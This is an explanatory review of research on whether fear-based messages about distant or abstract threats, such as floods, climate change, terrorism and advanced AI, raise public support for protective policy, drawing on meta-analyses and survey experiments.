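# Fear-based messages about distant and abstract threats, and public support for policy

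## What a fear appeal is and how its effect on policy support is measured

A fear appeal is a message warning that a harm will come unless people take a recommended step. Health campaigners have long used fear appeals against smoking, sunbathing and unsafe sex, and psychologists have studied them in experiments since the 1950s. Scientists, officials and activists also use them to warn about climate change, nuclear war and, more recently, the possibility that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. For these dangers, the recommended step is usually a law, a treaty or public spending, and the harm is often decades away or has never happened. Does frightening people about such a danger increase support for policy against it, and is the effect weaker when the danger is far off or hard to picture?

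In a leaflet, a campaign for public spending on flood defences could tell the residents of a river town that a flood will very probably hit their county next year and kill about 100 people. Or it could tell them that climate change will bring more flooding to many parts of the world over the coming decades. Most people would guess that the first leaflet would win more support for the spending. They may be right, but the two leaflets differ in several ways at once, so it takes some care to find out which differences matter, if any.

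### Threat and remedy

A fear appeal has two parts, a threat and a remedy. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19*, a review of research on fear during the pandemic, explains that such appeals usually tell people they will face something very bad unless they adopt the recommended behaviour. Its list of possible behaviours includes voting and supporting as well as purchasing and stopping, so the definition covers political warnings as well as the warnings on cigarette packets.

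Psychologists split a threat into severity (how bad the harm is) and susceptibility (how likely it is to reach the reader). *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), which pools the results of 127 articles, illustrates the difference with an old breast cancer message. Readers learn that one woman in fourteen will develop the disease. Adding "You also run that risk!" emphasizes susceptibility, while a statement that many women die of the disease emphasizes severity.

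The proposed remedy influences people through two efficacy beliefs, that the remedy would work (response efficacy) and that they can help bring it about (self-efficacy). A leaflet on HIV might address response efficacy by explaining that condoms greatly reduce transmission, and self-efficacy by explaining that they are easy to use every time.

In this research, "fear" can mean either the frightening content of a text or the feeling of the person who reads it. Only 71 of the 248 studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled measured the feeling. Most of the evidence therefore concerns frightening messages, and researchers usually have to infer whether fear itself persuaded people.

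A policy is harder to recommend in a fear appeal than a personal action, because individuals cannot carry it out themselves. A smoker who believes that quitting prevents cancer, and that she can quit, has what she needs to act. A person alarmed about floods or nuclear war cannot build a levee system or sign a treaty. A legislature has to pass the law, officials have to enforce it, and other countries may have to do the same. The relevant belief is therefore collective efficacy, the belief that a group of people can bring the remedy about. This is separate from response efficacy, since a person may think that a law would work but that no government will ever pass it, or that it would pass easily but achieve nothing.

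Fear appeals might shift stated support for a policy more easily than they change a health habit, because agreeing with a law in a survey takes almost no effort, while giving up cigarettes is hard. This reasoning does not extend to campaigning for a law, which takes up the campaigner's own time while the benefits are shared with people who did not campaign.

### Distance and abstractness

Psychological distance is how remote something seems in time, space, social relation or likelihood. The usual division into these four dimensions comes from Trope and Liberman's *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), which also proposes that people think about remote things more abstractly. A flood can be distant in time (it will come in thirty years), in space (it will come in another country), socially (it will hit people unlike oneself) or hypothetically (it may not come).

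Distance in this sense is subjective, so researchers have to ask people about it, and they have not agreed on how. Keller, Marsh and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change*, found 84 studies that measured or manipulated it in a wide variety of ways. Some questionnaires expressed temporal distance as a number of years, while others used phrases like "distant future". Several asked whether people feel the effects of climate change mostly nearby or mostly far away, so respondents who expected them in both places had no good answer. The four kinds of distance also do not always rise and fall together. In one study, children wrote questions about climate change for a panel of experts, and they placed present effects farther away geographically than future ones.

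Abstractness is a separate property. People can think of the same thing in concrete or abstract terms. *Abstract Mindsets Increase Believability of Spatially Distant Online Messages* gives the example of being environmentally friendly, which a person can think of concretely as cycling instead of driving or abstractly as making the world a better place. A concrete threat is a harm with known victims, places or events that a person can picture. An abstract threat is a harm that people know mainly through argument or forecast, without a familiar example.

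Distance and abstractness are separate properties of a threat, though people confuse them because distant threats are often abstract. If astronomers calculated that an asteroid would strike Lisbon on 14 June 2094, the threat would be distant in time and, for most of the world, in space, but it would be concrete because people could imagine the date, the city and the crater. A hidden weakness in the banking system could empty people's accounts this month and still be abstract to nearly all of them. The threat in a warning that AI might escape human control within five years would also be near in time and abstract. If such a warning failed to persuade people, bringing the date forward might not help, because the threat would still be abstract.

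### Four things a message might change

Researchers and campaigners who report that a message "worked" may mean any of four things. The message may have changed people's belief in the risk, or their policy support, meaning their stated agreement with a specific law or measure. It may have raised the issue's salience, meaning how high people rank it among important problems. Or it may have produced mobilisation, meaning that people signed something, wrote to someone, donated or voted.

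A message can easily change the earlier items on that list without changing the later ones. A person can believe that AI is dangerous and tell a pollster that she favours licensing it, yet rank the issue well below rent and hospitals and never contact her representative. For a legislator deciding what to spend a session on, how she ranks the issue and whether she contacts her representative matter more than her belief and her answer to the pollster.

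There is little research on how fear appeals affect behaviour, which is where it would be most useful. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review of 54 articles, found larger effects on attitudes than on intentions, and only one study that measured behaviour. In that study, health workers used a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and the fear appeal made no difference to how many people took the vaccine. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviours into a single figure for each sample. This had some justification, because the three agreed closely where a study measured them all, but only 17 of the 248 samples had all three measures. For the reasons already given, the gap between approving and acting is probably wider with policy, and an average across outcomes would hide it.

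### Survey experiments and effect sizes

Asking people how worried they are and whether they support a law is the simplest way to study the question, but it provides little evidence that worry causes support. Even if the answers are correlated, as they often will be, worried people may differ from unworried ones in politics, temperament or trust in scientists, any of which could explain their support.

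A survey experiment avoids this problem. Researchers randomly assign respondents to read different messages, or no message, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike in everything else, so a difference in their answers reflects the difference between the messages "plus some random noise", in the words of *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from EGAP, a network of researchers.

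To compare results across studies that used different questions and scales, researchers convert the difference into an effect size, usually d:

d = (average in the message group − average in the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. A d of 0.3 means the message moved the average answer by 0.3 standard deviations. The sign of d shows whether people moved towards the view or act the message recommends (positive) or away from it (negative).

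A message's effect on the percentage of people who support a law depends on how many already supported it. Suppose that attitudes to the law follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and that people support it if their attitude lies above some threshold. If half the comparison group supports the law, the threshold is that group's average. A message with d = 0.3 shifts the whole curve up by 0.3 standard deviations, which raises support from 50% to about 62%. A message with d = 0.08 raises it to about 53%. The same shifts add less support when opinion is already lopsided. Starting from 80%, d = 0.3 raises support to about 87% and d = 0.08 to about 82%.

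The 0.3 in this example is close to the average of 0.29 that Tannenbaum and colleagues found across their mostly health-related studies, but it would be a large effect for political opinions. Coppock (2016), in *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, a dissertation built on 20 survey experiments, concluded that people's opinions move slightly in the direction of the information they receive. A three-point shift could still decide a close vote if it lasted and the other side sent no leaflets.

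Small effects also take large samples to detect. By the standard formula, an experiment needs about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.3, and about 2,450 for a d of 0.08. A study of 400 people that finds "no effect" of a warning rules out a large effect but provides little evidence about a small one.

### Why near and far messages are hard to compare

To learn whether distance matters, researchers have to compare a near message with a far one, not just compare each with no message. Brügger, Dessai and colleagues (2015), in *Psychological responses to the proximity of climate change*, describe an experiment that did not make this direct comparison. Members of the public saw a poster about a local effect of climate change, such as forest fires or a beetle infestation, a poster about rising seas worldwide, or no poster. The local poster made people more willing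 to act than no poster did, and the global one did not. Because the researchers did not test the two posters against each other, these results don't establish that the local one worked better. One result can be statistically significant and another just miss significance even when they barely differ.

Even a direct comparison leaves a deeper problem, the main one in this field, which *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) explains using experiments on war. Researchers describe a country that is developing nuclear weapons, call it "a democracy" for some respondents and "not a democracy" for others, and ask whether they would support an attack on it. Respondents may be more reluctant to attack the democracy because it is a democracy, or because the words "a democracy" make them more likely to imagine a country in Europe. Random assignment guarantees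 that the wording caused the difference in answers, but it can't separate these explanations, because the wording changed both beliefs. To attribute the difference to the belief about democracy, researchers need respondents' other beliefs about the scenario to be the same under both wordings, a condition that Dafoe and colleagues call information equivalence. They reviewed experiments built on such scenarios and found any awareness of the problem in only 14%.

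Warnings about near and far threats usually differ in plausibility, severity and familiarity as well as in distance, and any of these could drive the response. A flood next year sounds more certain than one in 2060, and a flood across a whole country sounds worse than one in a single county. People know what a flood in their own valley looks like but may not be able to picture one in Bangladesh.

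Some of the errors favour distance instead. *How Psychological Distance shapes Americans' Climate Change Preferences* (Wang, Tan and Tsai, 2025) describes an experiment in which Minnesotans read about climate change harming people in Minnesota, animals in Minnesota or people in Kenya. Those who read about Kenyans felt closer to the problem and were more willing to donate than those who read about people in Minnesota. The likely explanation is that Kenyans seemed more believable victims, and that this outweighed the benefit of a nearer threat.

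Dafoe and colleagues tested several ways to keep the two groups of respondents from imagining different scenarios. Asking respondents to consider the scenario in the abstract did not help. Specifying background details helped only with those details and closely related ones. Dafoe and colleagues also recommend asking respondents what they assumed about unstated details, to check whether both groups imagined the same scenario.

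Wang and colleagues took the route of spelling things out. They showed 700 American Republicans five imaginary floods each and varied five features of every flood independently and at random:

- place (the reader's own county, or one in a faraway state)
- time (one year ahead, or ten)
- likelihood (extremely likely, or slightly)
- the politics of the area (many Republican voters, or many Democratic ones)
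- severity (about 100 dead, or a handful injured)

With the features separated this way, severity raised the share of climate-friendly answers by 3 to 10 percentage points, and Republican victims raised it by 2 to 5. Place, time and likelihood mostly made no detectable difference. Severity and the victims' politics affected support for spending more than they affected how people ranked climate change against the economy, education and Social Security.

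These results come from an unpublished draft and from one party in one country, and "many Republican voters" is a partisan cue as much as a measure of distance. The design varied how distant the danger was, but the danger was always a concrete one, flooding, which everyone can picture. The results therefore cannot show how people respond to a danger with no precedent.

Three views of fear appeals lead to different expectations about distant and abstract threats. The first is that fear persuades people as long as they also hear of a remedy they believe in. The second is that people support protective policy more when a threat has just struck or seems about to. The third, and the least encouraging for anyone warning of advanced AI, is that distant and abstract threats leave people unmoved.

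## The view that fear persuades when people are offered a remedy

In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach published an experiment in which high-school students heard talks on dental hygiene, some more frightening than others. The students who heard the most frightening talk followed its advice least, which suggested that campaigners should not scare people too much.

Janis explained such results by treating fear as a drive. As *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* summarizes his theory, frightened people want the feeling to stop. They can get relief by taking the recommended step if it seems likely to remove the danger, or by ignoring the frightening information if the step seems inadequate. Janis thought excessive fear pushes people towards ignoring the information, so persuasion should rise with fear up to a point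 and then fall, in an upside-down U.

To test whether very frightening messages work better or worse than moderate ones, researchers need at least three levels of fear in the same study, because one team's moderate message may be milder than another team's weak one. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 21 samples that met this condition. On average, the most frightening message was about as effective as the moderate one (d = −0.05, 95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24). They concluded that, beyond a certain level, more fear probably doesn't make a message more persuasive, but doesn't make it less persuasive either.

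That conclusion is less certain than it sounds, because the interval includes both a moderate loss and a moderate gain, and the individual samples ranged from −2.58 to 1.06. The 1953 experiment is not one of the 21. Janis and Feshbach's 1954 paper is in the wider collection. In that paper, the frightening message did slightly worse than the comparison among people with low anxiety (−0.14) and much worse among anxious people (−0.68). The upside-down U may also hold within individuals. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, cite newer studies that compare the same person's responses at different levels of fear and find a rise and then a fall. A warning can probably be too frightening for a particular person, but there is little reason to expect a very frightening message to do worse than a moderate one across a whole audience.

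### Two appraisals

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, gave a different account of why frightening messages fail in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). In her extended parallel process model, the outcome depends on how the reader's fear compares with her confidence in the remedy. Witte took from the psychologist Howard Leventhal the idea that people can respond to a threat in two ways, by controlling the danger or by controlling their fear. She added an account of what sends a person one way or the other:

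1. The reader appraises the threat. She considers how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to reach her. If it seems trivial or remote, she loses interest and the message has little effect.
2. If the threat seems both serious and likely, she becomes afraid, and the fear makes her appraise the remedy. She considers whether it would work and whether she could carry it out.
3. If she is confident on both counts, she deals with the danger by doing what the message recommends.
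4. If she is not, she deals with the fear. She may deny the risk, avoid the subject or decide that the message is manipulative.

The model implies that making a threat more frightening should persuade people who trust the remedy and drive those who do not further into denial. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable (threat) depends on another (efficacy).

Some experiments fit the model very well. Wong and Cappella (2009) showed smokers antismoking messages and measured their intention to quit. By Tannenbaum and colleagues' calculations, a stronger threat had no effect when the message gave little reason for confidence in quitting (d = −0.01) and a large effect when it gave more (d = 0.81), with nearly 280 people in each comparison. Smalec and Klingle (2000) studied messages urging people with bulimia to seek help. Some messages assured them that this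 would be easy, and others warned that it would be hard to admit the problem to a stranger. The effect of a stronger threat was 1.40 with the assurance and −0.60 with the warning, though each figure comes from only 22 people.

There is also evidence of the denial in step 4. In two studies by Brown and colleagues, smokers and regular drinkers looked at booklets with more or less distressing pictures. The more distressing booklets got worse ratings and lowered people's sense of risk. *Reactions to threatening health messages* describes a study in which other participants had to predict these reactions. They correctly expected the more distressing booklets to cause more anxiety, but wrongly expected them to get better ratings and raise people's sense of risk. A campaigner's belief that a message will work is therefore weak evidence that it will.

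### The largest collection of experiments

Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled the results of many studies in a meta-analysis to see which of these ideas hold up in general. They screened 430 reports and kept 127 articles, which covered 27,372 people. They included studies in which experimenters varied how frightening a message was and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The average effect was 0.29, with a confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.35, and standard checks gave no sign that missing studies had inflated it. The participants' average age was about 23, and 145 of the samples consisted of university students.

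Effects varied a great deal between samples. Some features of the message and the recommended action went with larger ones, as these figures from Tannenbaum and colleagues show:

| Feature | Average d | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message included an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| No efficacy statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Stressed severity and susceptibility | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |
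| Stressed susceptibility only | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.79 | 20 |
| Stressed severity only | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |
| Stressed neither | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.27 | 17 |
| Recommended a one-off action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommended a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |

If half of a comparison group already held the recommended view, the effect of 0.43 for messages with an efficacy statement would raise the share to about 67%, while the effect of 0.21 for messages without one would raise it to about 58%. Vaccination is a one-off action, and regular exercise is a repeated one. The effect was larger by about 0.03 for every ten percentage points more women in a sample. Effects also looked larger in East Asian samples than in Western ones (0.47 against 0.26), but the intervals overlapped.

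These comparisons are weaker evidence than the experiments behind them. Nobody randomly assigned some studies to recommend one-off actions and others to recommend repeated ones, so the two sets of studies may differ in other ways. The efficacy comparison has a further problem. When a study had several comparison groups, Tannenbaum and colleagues used the one that had seen no message, if there was one. In such a study, people who read a fear appeal with an efficacy statement learned about both the threat and the remedy, while the comparison group learned about neither. Some of the extra effect of messages with efficacy statements could therefore come from the information about the remedy, which might have persuaded people without any fear.

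Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, action or audience for which fear appeals backfired on average. The lowest average effect, −0.11, was for messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as tanning, but its confidence interval ran from −0.41 to 0.18, so the true effect could easily be zero. Messages without an efficacy statement still had a positive effect, which counts against the claim that fear without a remedy usually backfires, but not against the milder claim that fear works less well without one.

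### Six stricter experiments

Two years earlier, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) had reached a much more cautious conclusion in *Threatening communication*. They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured what people did. The simplest version of this design has four groups, one for each combination of strong or weak threat with high or low efficacy. Researchers can then measure the effect of a stronger threat while the information about the remedy stays the same.

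Only six studies qualified. In these, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and higher efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was strong (d = 0.71). Witte predicted this interaction. When efficacy was low, the estimated effect of a stronger threat was negative and just short of statistical significance. Peters and colleagues blamed the conflicting results in the wider literature on flawed methods. They advised campaigners to use threatening messages only when pilot studies show that the campaign raises efficacy.

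The results of the two meta-analyses differ less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that a threat persuades people when efficacy is high, with effects of similar size. Their results differ when efficacy is low, and three features of their methods help explain why.

The two meta-analyses differ first in what they counted as low efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared messages that contained an efficacy statement with messages that did not. Readers of a message that mentions no remedy rely on what they already believe. Someone who reads a frightening leaflet about HIV may already know that condoms work and that she can use them. Many readers of the messages without efficacy statements were probably in this position, so the average effect of those messages could be positive even if people with no confidence in the remedy responded with denial. Peters and colleagues looked at experiments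 that had deliberately made efficacy high for some participants and low for others, which is closer to what the model describes.

They also measured different outcomes. Peters and colleagues measured only behaviour, while Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged it with attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change. When Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed the outcomes separately, messages that stressed only severity changed attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour (interval −0.08 to 0.42). Messages that stressed both severity and susceptibility changed all three.

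Six experiments are also too few to show whether a threat without efficacy does slight harm, slight good or nothing. Peters and colleagues' strict inclusion rules gave a cleaner test of the model but excluded nearly all of the literature. Their result is good evidence that efficacy matters for behaviour, but much weaker evidence that threats backfire without it.

### Which kind of efficacy matters

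Unlike the other two teams, Bigsby and Albarracín separated the two kinds of efficacy information, that the remedy works and that the reader can carry it out. They pooled 158 comparisons from 84 papers, with 19,736 people, and focused on intentions and behaviour, leaving out attitudes. The average effect was 0.31, very close to the earlier figure.

Fear appeals worked better when they said the remedy was effective (an average d of 0.35, against 0.18 without this information). Telling people they could carry it out made no detectable difference (0.29 with this information and 0.31 without). This surprised Bigsby and Albarracín, because under Witte's model and most of its rivals, an appeal needs both kinds of information.

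They then analysed 19 comparisons in which everyone saw a frightening message and only the efficacy information varied. Information about how well the remedy works raised intentions and behaviour by 0.73. When the message also encouraged readers about their own ability, the effect was 0.81, which is not a meaningful difference given the small samples. These figures are close to the 0.71 that Peters and colleagues found for efficacy under a strong threat. In both analyses, improving the information about the remedy in a frightening message had a larger effect than making the threat more frightening.

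The finding on self-efficacy is less solid. Only one of the 84 papers, by Wurtele and Maddux (1987), varied self-efficacy on its own, in messages about exercise. By Tannenbaum and colleagues' calculations, the threat in that study had its largest effect when the message gave no efficacy information (1.42), and no effect when it gave only self-efficacy information (−0.11). The model does not predict this pattern, but each figure comes from 40 people and is uncertain by more than 0.6 in either direction. The usual assurances may also be too weak to change what people think they can do. For example, a smoker who has failed to quit four times may not believe a message that says quitting is easy.

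### The dispute over backfire

Kok, Peters, Kessels and colleagues (2018), in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, reviewed the evidence again and concluded that it does not support the claim that fear appeals have positive effects. A commentary, *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour*, summarizes their argument as two claims, that no convincing experiment shows fear appeals work on people with low self-efficacy, and that smokers have low self-efficacy for quitting. If both claims are right, fear is least likely to work on the people antismoking campaigners most want to reach.

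White and Albarracín (2018) disagreed in *Investigating Belief Falsehood. Fear Appeals Do Change Behavior in Experimental Laboratory Studies*. The dispute is largely between two groups of researchers. Peters, Ruiter and Kok wrote the 2013 meta-analysis and co-wrote the 2018 review, while Albarracín co-wrote both of the more favourable meta-analyses. Health organizations also disagree. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favour fear appeals, but the Drug Free Action Alliance, an American organization, considers them ineffective.

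Fear-based messages do seem to backfire in individual studies. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes one in which Nyhan and colleagues showed people images of sick children to make the dangers of refusing vaccines vivid. The images strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Witte's model would roughly predict this if the viewers already distrusted vaccines, since the message would have frightened them and left them with a remedy they also feared.

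There is little evidence, though, that fear without efficacy generally backfires. Bigsby and Albarracín looked at messages that actively undermined the remedy, for example by saying that people can catch HIV even while using a condom. If such fear usually backfired, these messages should have done harm, but their average effect was positive (0.23 across 17 comparisons). It was still positive (0.17) in the eight comparisons where the message undermined both the remedy and the reader's confidence in herself. Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that researchers may have written the frightening versions to be more persuasive in other ways, so these figures could overstate the effect of fear. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with a strong tendency to backfire. It is likely that fear without a credible remedy usually persuades people weakly or not at all, and does harm in particular cases that researchers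 cannot yet predict.

### When the harm would come

None of these averages shows whether fear works less well for distant threats. For each study, Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded the delay between reading the message and answering the questions, but not how soon the harm would come or whether people could easily picture it.

The measure of delay is still useful because it shows whether the effects last. Among messages that did not mention death, the average effect was 0.34 on the same day and 0.46 after more than two weeks. Among messages that did, it was 0.16 and 0.35. The later measurements come from different and fewer studies, so they don't show that effects grow over time, but the effects did not vanish once people left the laboratory.

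Some of the studies in the collection varied how distant the threat was, but the results listed there don't show whether distance matters. Smith and Stutts (2003) compared antismoking advertisements about short-term damage to a smoker's appearance with advertisements about long-term damage to health. Tannenbaum and colleagues listed the results by gender and ethnic group, which hides the contrast in timing. Powell (1965) varied whether a message threatened the listener, the listener's family or the nation. The effects were −0.52 for threats to the listener, 0.84 for threats to the family and 0.01 for threats to the nation. Each figure comes from fewer than 30 people and could be off by about 0.75 in either direction, so the results are too imprecise to show that threats to the family persuade people more than threats to the nation.

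Witte's model gives a reason to expect warnings about distant threats to be less persuasive. In the model, people appraise the threat first, and if they think it is unlikely to reach them, they don't go on to consider the remedy. So a better remedy would not make people respond to a warning about a danger they expect to arrive after they are dead. A campaigner would first have to persuade them that it could reach them or someone they care about.

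### From personal habits to laws

When the proposed remedy is a law, response efficacy is the belief that the law would work, and self-efficacy is the belief that one's own signature, letter or vote would help to get it passed.

In a town that wants public money for flood defences, a frightened resident who thinks a levee would hold and that the council reads its letters has a reason to write to the council. Her neighbour also trusts the levee but thinks the council has already made up its mind. He may well tell a pollster he supports the spending and then do nothing more. A third resident expects the levee to fail. Under the model, he would probably deal with his fear instead of the danger, perhaps by telling himself that the river has never reached his street.

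If the translation is right, response efficacy should matter for both policy support and mobilisation, while self-efficacy should matter mainly for mobilisation. Bigsby and Albarracín's results would then suggest that a warning should explain how the proposed law would reduce the danger. Their finding that self-efficacy information adds little is harder to apply to policy. Most people can learn to floss, so a leaflet can truthfully tell them that they can. But one letter or vote very rarely decides whether a law passes, and readers know this, so campaigners may have to build collective efficacy instead.

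The results on one-off actions are more encouraging for campaigners, since voting and signing a petition take one decision each. Pressing a legislature for years is more like exercising every week, and if the comparison holds, fear would do less to sustain it.

Applying these meta-analyses to policy support is extrapolation, because they contain very little evidence on it. Stated agreement with a law is an attitude. Peters and colleagues counted only behaviour, and Bigsby and Albarracín counted only intentions and behaviour, so neither analysis could include a study that measured only policy support. Tannenbaum and colleagues included attitudes, but typically towards things like smoking and speeding. Experiments with dire climate messages, and an Oxford experiment with fearful and hopeful messages about AI, are more relevant.

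The nearest category in the meta-analyses is "environment and society", a mixed group of studies that need not involve any law. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.24 across 13 samples in this category, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.45. Bigsby and Albarracín, who excluded attitudes, found an effect of 0.06 across 11 comparisons and 2,228 people, the smallest for any of their topics. An effect of 0.06 would raise agreement from 50% to about 52%.

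## The view that immediate threats move people towards protective policy

Political scientists have studied how fear affects votes and laws, mostly in the United States and often in the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many have concluded that people who feel threatened support measures that promise to protect them, sometimes even measures they would normally oppose. If they are right, a campaign for flood defences should win the most support in the weeks after a flood.

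Most of this research concerns threats that had just struck or that people could watch on the news. Researchers have seldom compared these with distant threats, so they know more about how people respond to immediate threats than about whether immediacy causes those responses.

### Anxiety and party loyalty

Marcus, Neuman and MacKuen (2000) propose in *Affective Intelligence and Political Judgment* that voters make decisions in two ways. Mostly they follow habit, sometimes without thinking, and party loyalty is a central habit in politics. Occasionally they stop and weigh their options.

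In affective intelligence theory, emotion determines whether people rely on habit. People who feel calm or enthusiastic carry on as before. People who notice something new or threatening become anxious, which interrupts their habits. They look for information about the threat and rely on it more than on their party. Anger has the opposite effect in the theory. Angry people fall back on habit and tradition, according to a summary by Heterodox Academy, a network of academics.

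Suppose a woman in the river town has always voted for a party that opposes spending on levees. In a dry year, she would probably agree with her party. If her street were flooded, she might read the engineers' report and decide that the party is wrong. A warning that made people anxious could therefore win support from voters of both parties. It could also lead her to read the report and find it unconvincing, since the theory predicts that anxious people will think more about an issue, not that they will reach a particular conclusion.

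The early evidence came from election surveys. Marcus and MacKuen (1993), in *Anxiety, Enthusiasm, and the Vote*, found that anxious voters paid more attention to the campaign, learned more and relied less on their usual cues. But anxiety may not have caused any of this. For example, a president's supporters might desert him first and then feel anxious about it.

Brader (2005), in *Striking a Responsive Chord*, used an experiment to avoid this problem. In the summer of 1998 he recruited 286 adults in Massachusetts, where two Democrats were competing in a primary for governor. He told them he was studying what people learn from television news. They watched half of a news broadcast, interrupted midway by a campaign advertisement he had made for the study.

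The fear experiment used 118 of these people. All of them heard a negative script about problems such as crime, drugs and failing schools, which ended by contrasting the candidates. One group heard it without music and saw bland pictures of towns and government buildings. The other heard it with tense, discordant music and saw grainy black-and-white pictures of violence and drug use.

The results fit the theory. The share of people who moved from indifference or opposition to supporting the advertisement's sponsor was 26 percentage points higher with the frightening version than with the bland one. Brader's test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 42 points, so the effect was probably real but its size is very uncertain. Viewers of the frightening version also based their choice less on their earlier preference and more on their current view of the candidates. They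 were 21 points more likely to remember a later news item about schools, but no more likely to remember unrelated items.

The experiment is only a partial test, though. Both candidates were Democrats, so it could show whether fear loosened people's attachment to a candidate, but not to a party. Only 30% of the participants could name their preferred candidate beforehand, so many had no strong preference to overcome. Participants also answered soon after watching, and Brader warns that one advertisement's effect may fade or that the other side may respond to it.

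The frightening advertisement raised the share of people who said they would definitely vote by 8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. In a companion experiment with 116 people, uplifting music and pictures of children raised it by 29 points. The two estimates are so imprecise that they do not differ significantly from each other, and the hopeful advertisement had a different script, so the experiments do not show that hope gets more people to the polls than fear does.

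Other researchers doubt the theory's account of the cause. *The anxious and ambivalent partisan* lists several objections, including that people's preferences may drive their emotions and that survey questions about anxiety may pick up mixed feelings about one's own party. *Emotion and Political Judgment* considers whether any pattern of emotions that violates a partisan's expectations could trigger careful thought. If so, a Republican who feels enthusiastic about a Democrat would have as much reason to stop and think as one who feels anxious about a fellow Republican.

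### Fear and anger after 11 September

Terrorism is the best-studied concrete threat in this literature. After the 2001 attacks, Americans already believed that the danger existed. The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003) reports that people in one national study put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack in the next year at 20%, and the average American's at 48%.

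That study was an experiment by Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003), reported in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*. They randomly assigned a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans, aged 13 to 88, to conditions meant to make them afraid or angry about the attacks through real news coverage. The team chose video clips that had aroused the intended emotion in pilot tests, according to their account quoted in Schneier's *Security Perception* (2008).

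Fear led people to estimate higher risks and plan more precautions, while anger had the opposite effect. Emotions people felt before the experiment showed the same pattern. Men gave lower risk estimates than women did, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80% of that gap.

According to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003), angry people favoured tougher measures, such as deportation, while frightened people were more conciliatory. A politician seeking public support for a crackdown would therefore have done better to make people angry than afraid, even though the frightened group thought another attack more likely.

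This experiment compared fear with anger, so it does not show how much either emotion changed people's views. The clips differed in content as well as in the emotion they aroused, and pilot tests of emotion cannot guarantee that the clips conveyed equivalent information.

Still, the result is a reason not to treat every response to terrorism as a response to fear. Wayne, in *Terrified or Enraged?*, suggests that anger may matter more than fear in countries where terrorism is rare. Lambert, in *An anger based framework for understanding terrorism driven shift*, suggests that the same may be true of the shift towards conservative views that often follows attacks. Anger usually requires someone to blame, and a flood, unlike a terrorist attack, may not have a culprit. Campaigners therefore cannot assume that a flood will affect opinion as an attack does.

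### Seeing a threat and feeling anxious

A person can think that an attack is likely without feeling frightened. Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (2005), in *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies*, found that this distinction mattered a great deal for people's views on policy. They interviewed 1,549 American adults by telephone between October 2001 and March 2002. To measure perceived threat, they asked how concerned people were about another attack, about biological or chemical weapons, and about harm to themselves, friends or relatives. To measure anxiety, they asked how often people had felt anxious, scared, worried or frightened, and how far the attacks had shaken their sense of safety.

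Perceived threat was far more common than anxiety. About 86% of people were very or somewhat concerned about another attack, but fewer than a third had felt scared or frightened at least sometimes. The two were distinct but correlated (0.57).

Huddy and colleagues then estimated how threat and anxiety each predicted people's views, holding constant the other, as well as party, ideology, education and other characteristics. The figures below show, in percentage points, how much more or less likely a politically moderate white man was to hold each view if his level of threat or anxiety was very high (95th percentile) rather than very low (5th percentile).

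| View | High perceived threat | High anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Supports military action in Afghanistan | +21 | −14 |
| Wants the US to be active in world affairs | +11 | −10 |
| Wants the US to take the leading role | +24 | −14 |
| Approves of President Bush | +10 | −8 |
| Supports special surveillance of Arabs and Arab-Americans | +23 | +1 |
| Supports extra security checks on Arab visitors | +19 | +11 |
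| Supports tighter visa rules | +19 | −5 |

Perceived threat predicted support for every measure. Anxiety predicted opposition to the war and to involvement abroad, but had no clear relationship with support for the three domestic measures. Huddy and colleagues explain that anxious people were trying to avoid danger. War looked dangerous to them because it might provoke another attack, while surveillance of Arabs posed no danger to most respondents.

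Support for the war was higher among people who perceived more threat and lower among people who were more anxious, by about the same amount per standard deviation. If these relationships are causal, a message that raised perceived threat and anxiety equally would leave support almost unchanged, which makes it hard to frighten the public into supporting a risky policy. This is less of a problem for flood defences, because levees do not frighten people. A treaty that might provoke a rival country could meet the same resistance as the war did.

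The relationships may not be causal, since this was a survey. Opponents of the war, for instance, may have reported more distress because the questions asked about feelings towards "the terrorist attacks and the U.S. response". To check this, Huddy and colleagues interviewed the same people again in October 2002 and asked only about their feelings towards anti-American terrorists. Anxiety still predicted opposition to war, in this case the planned war in Iraq.

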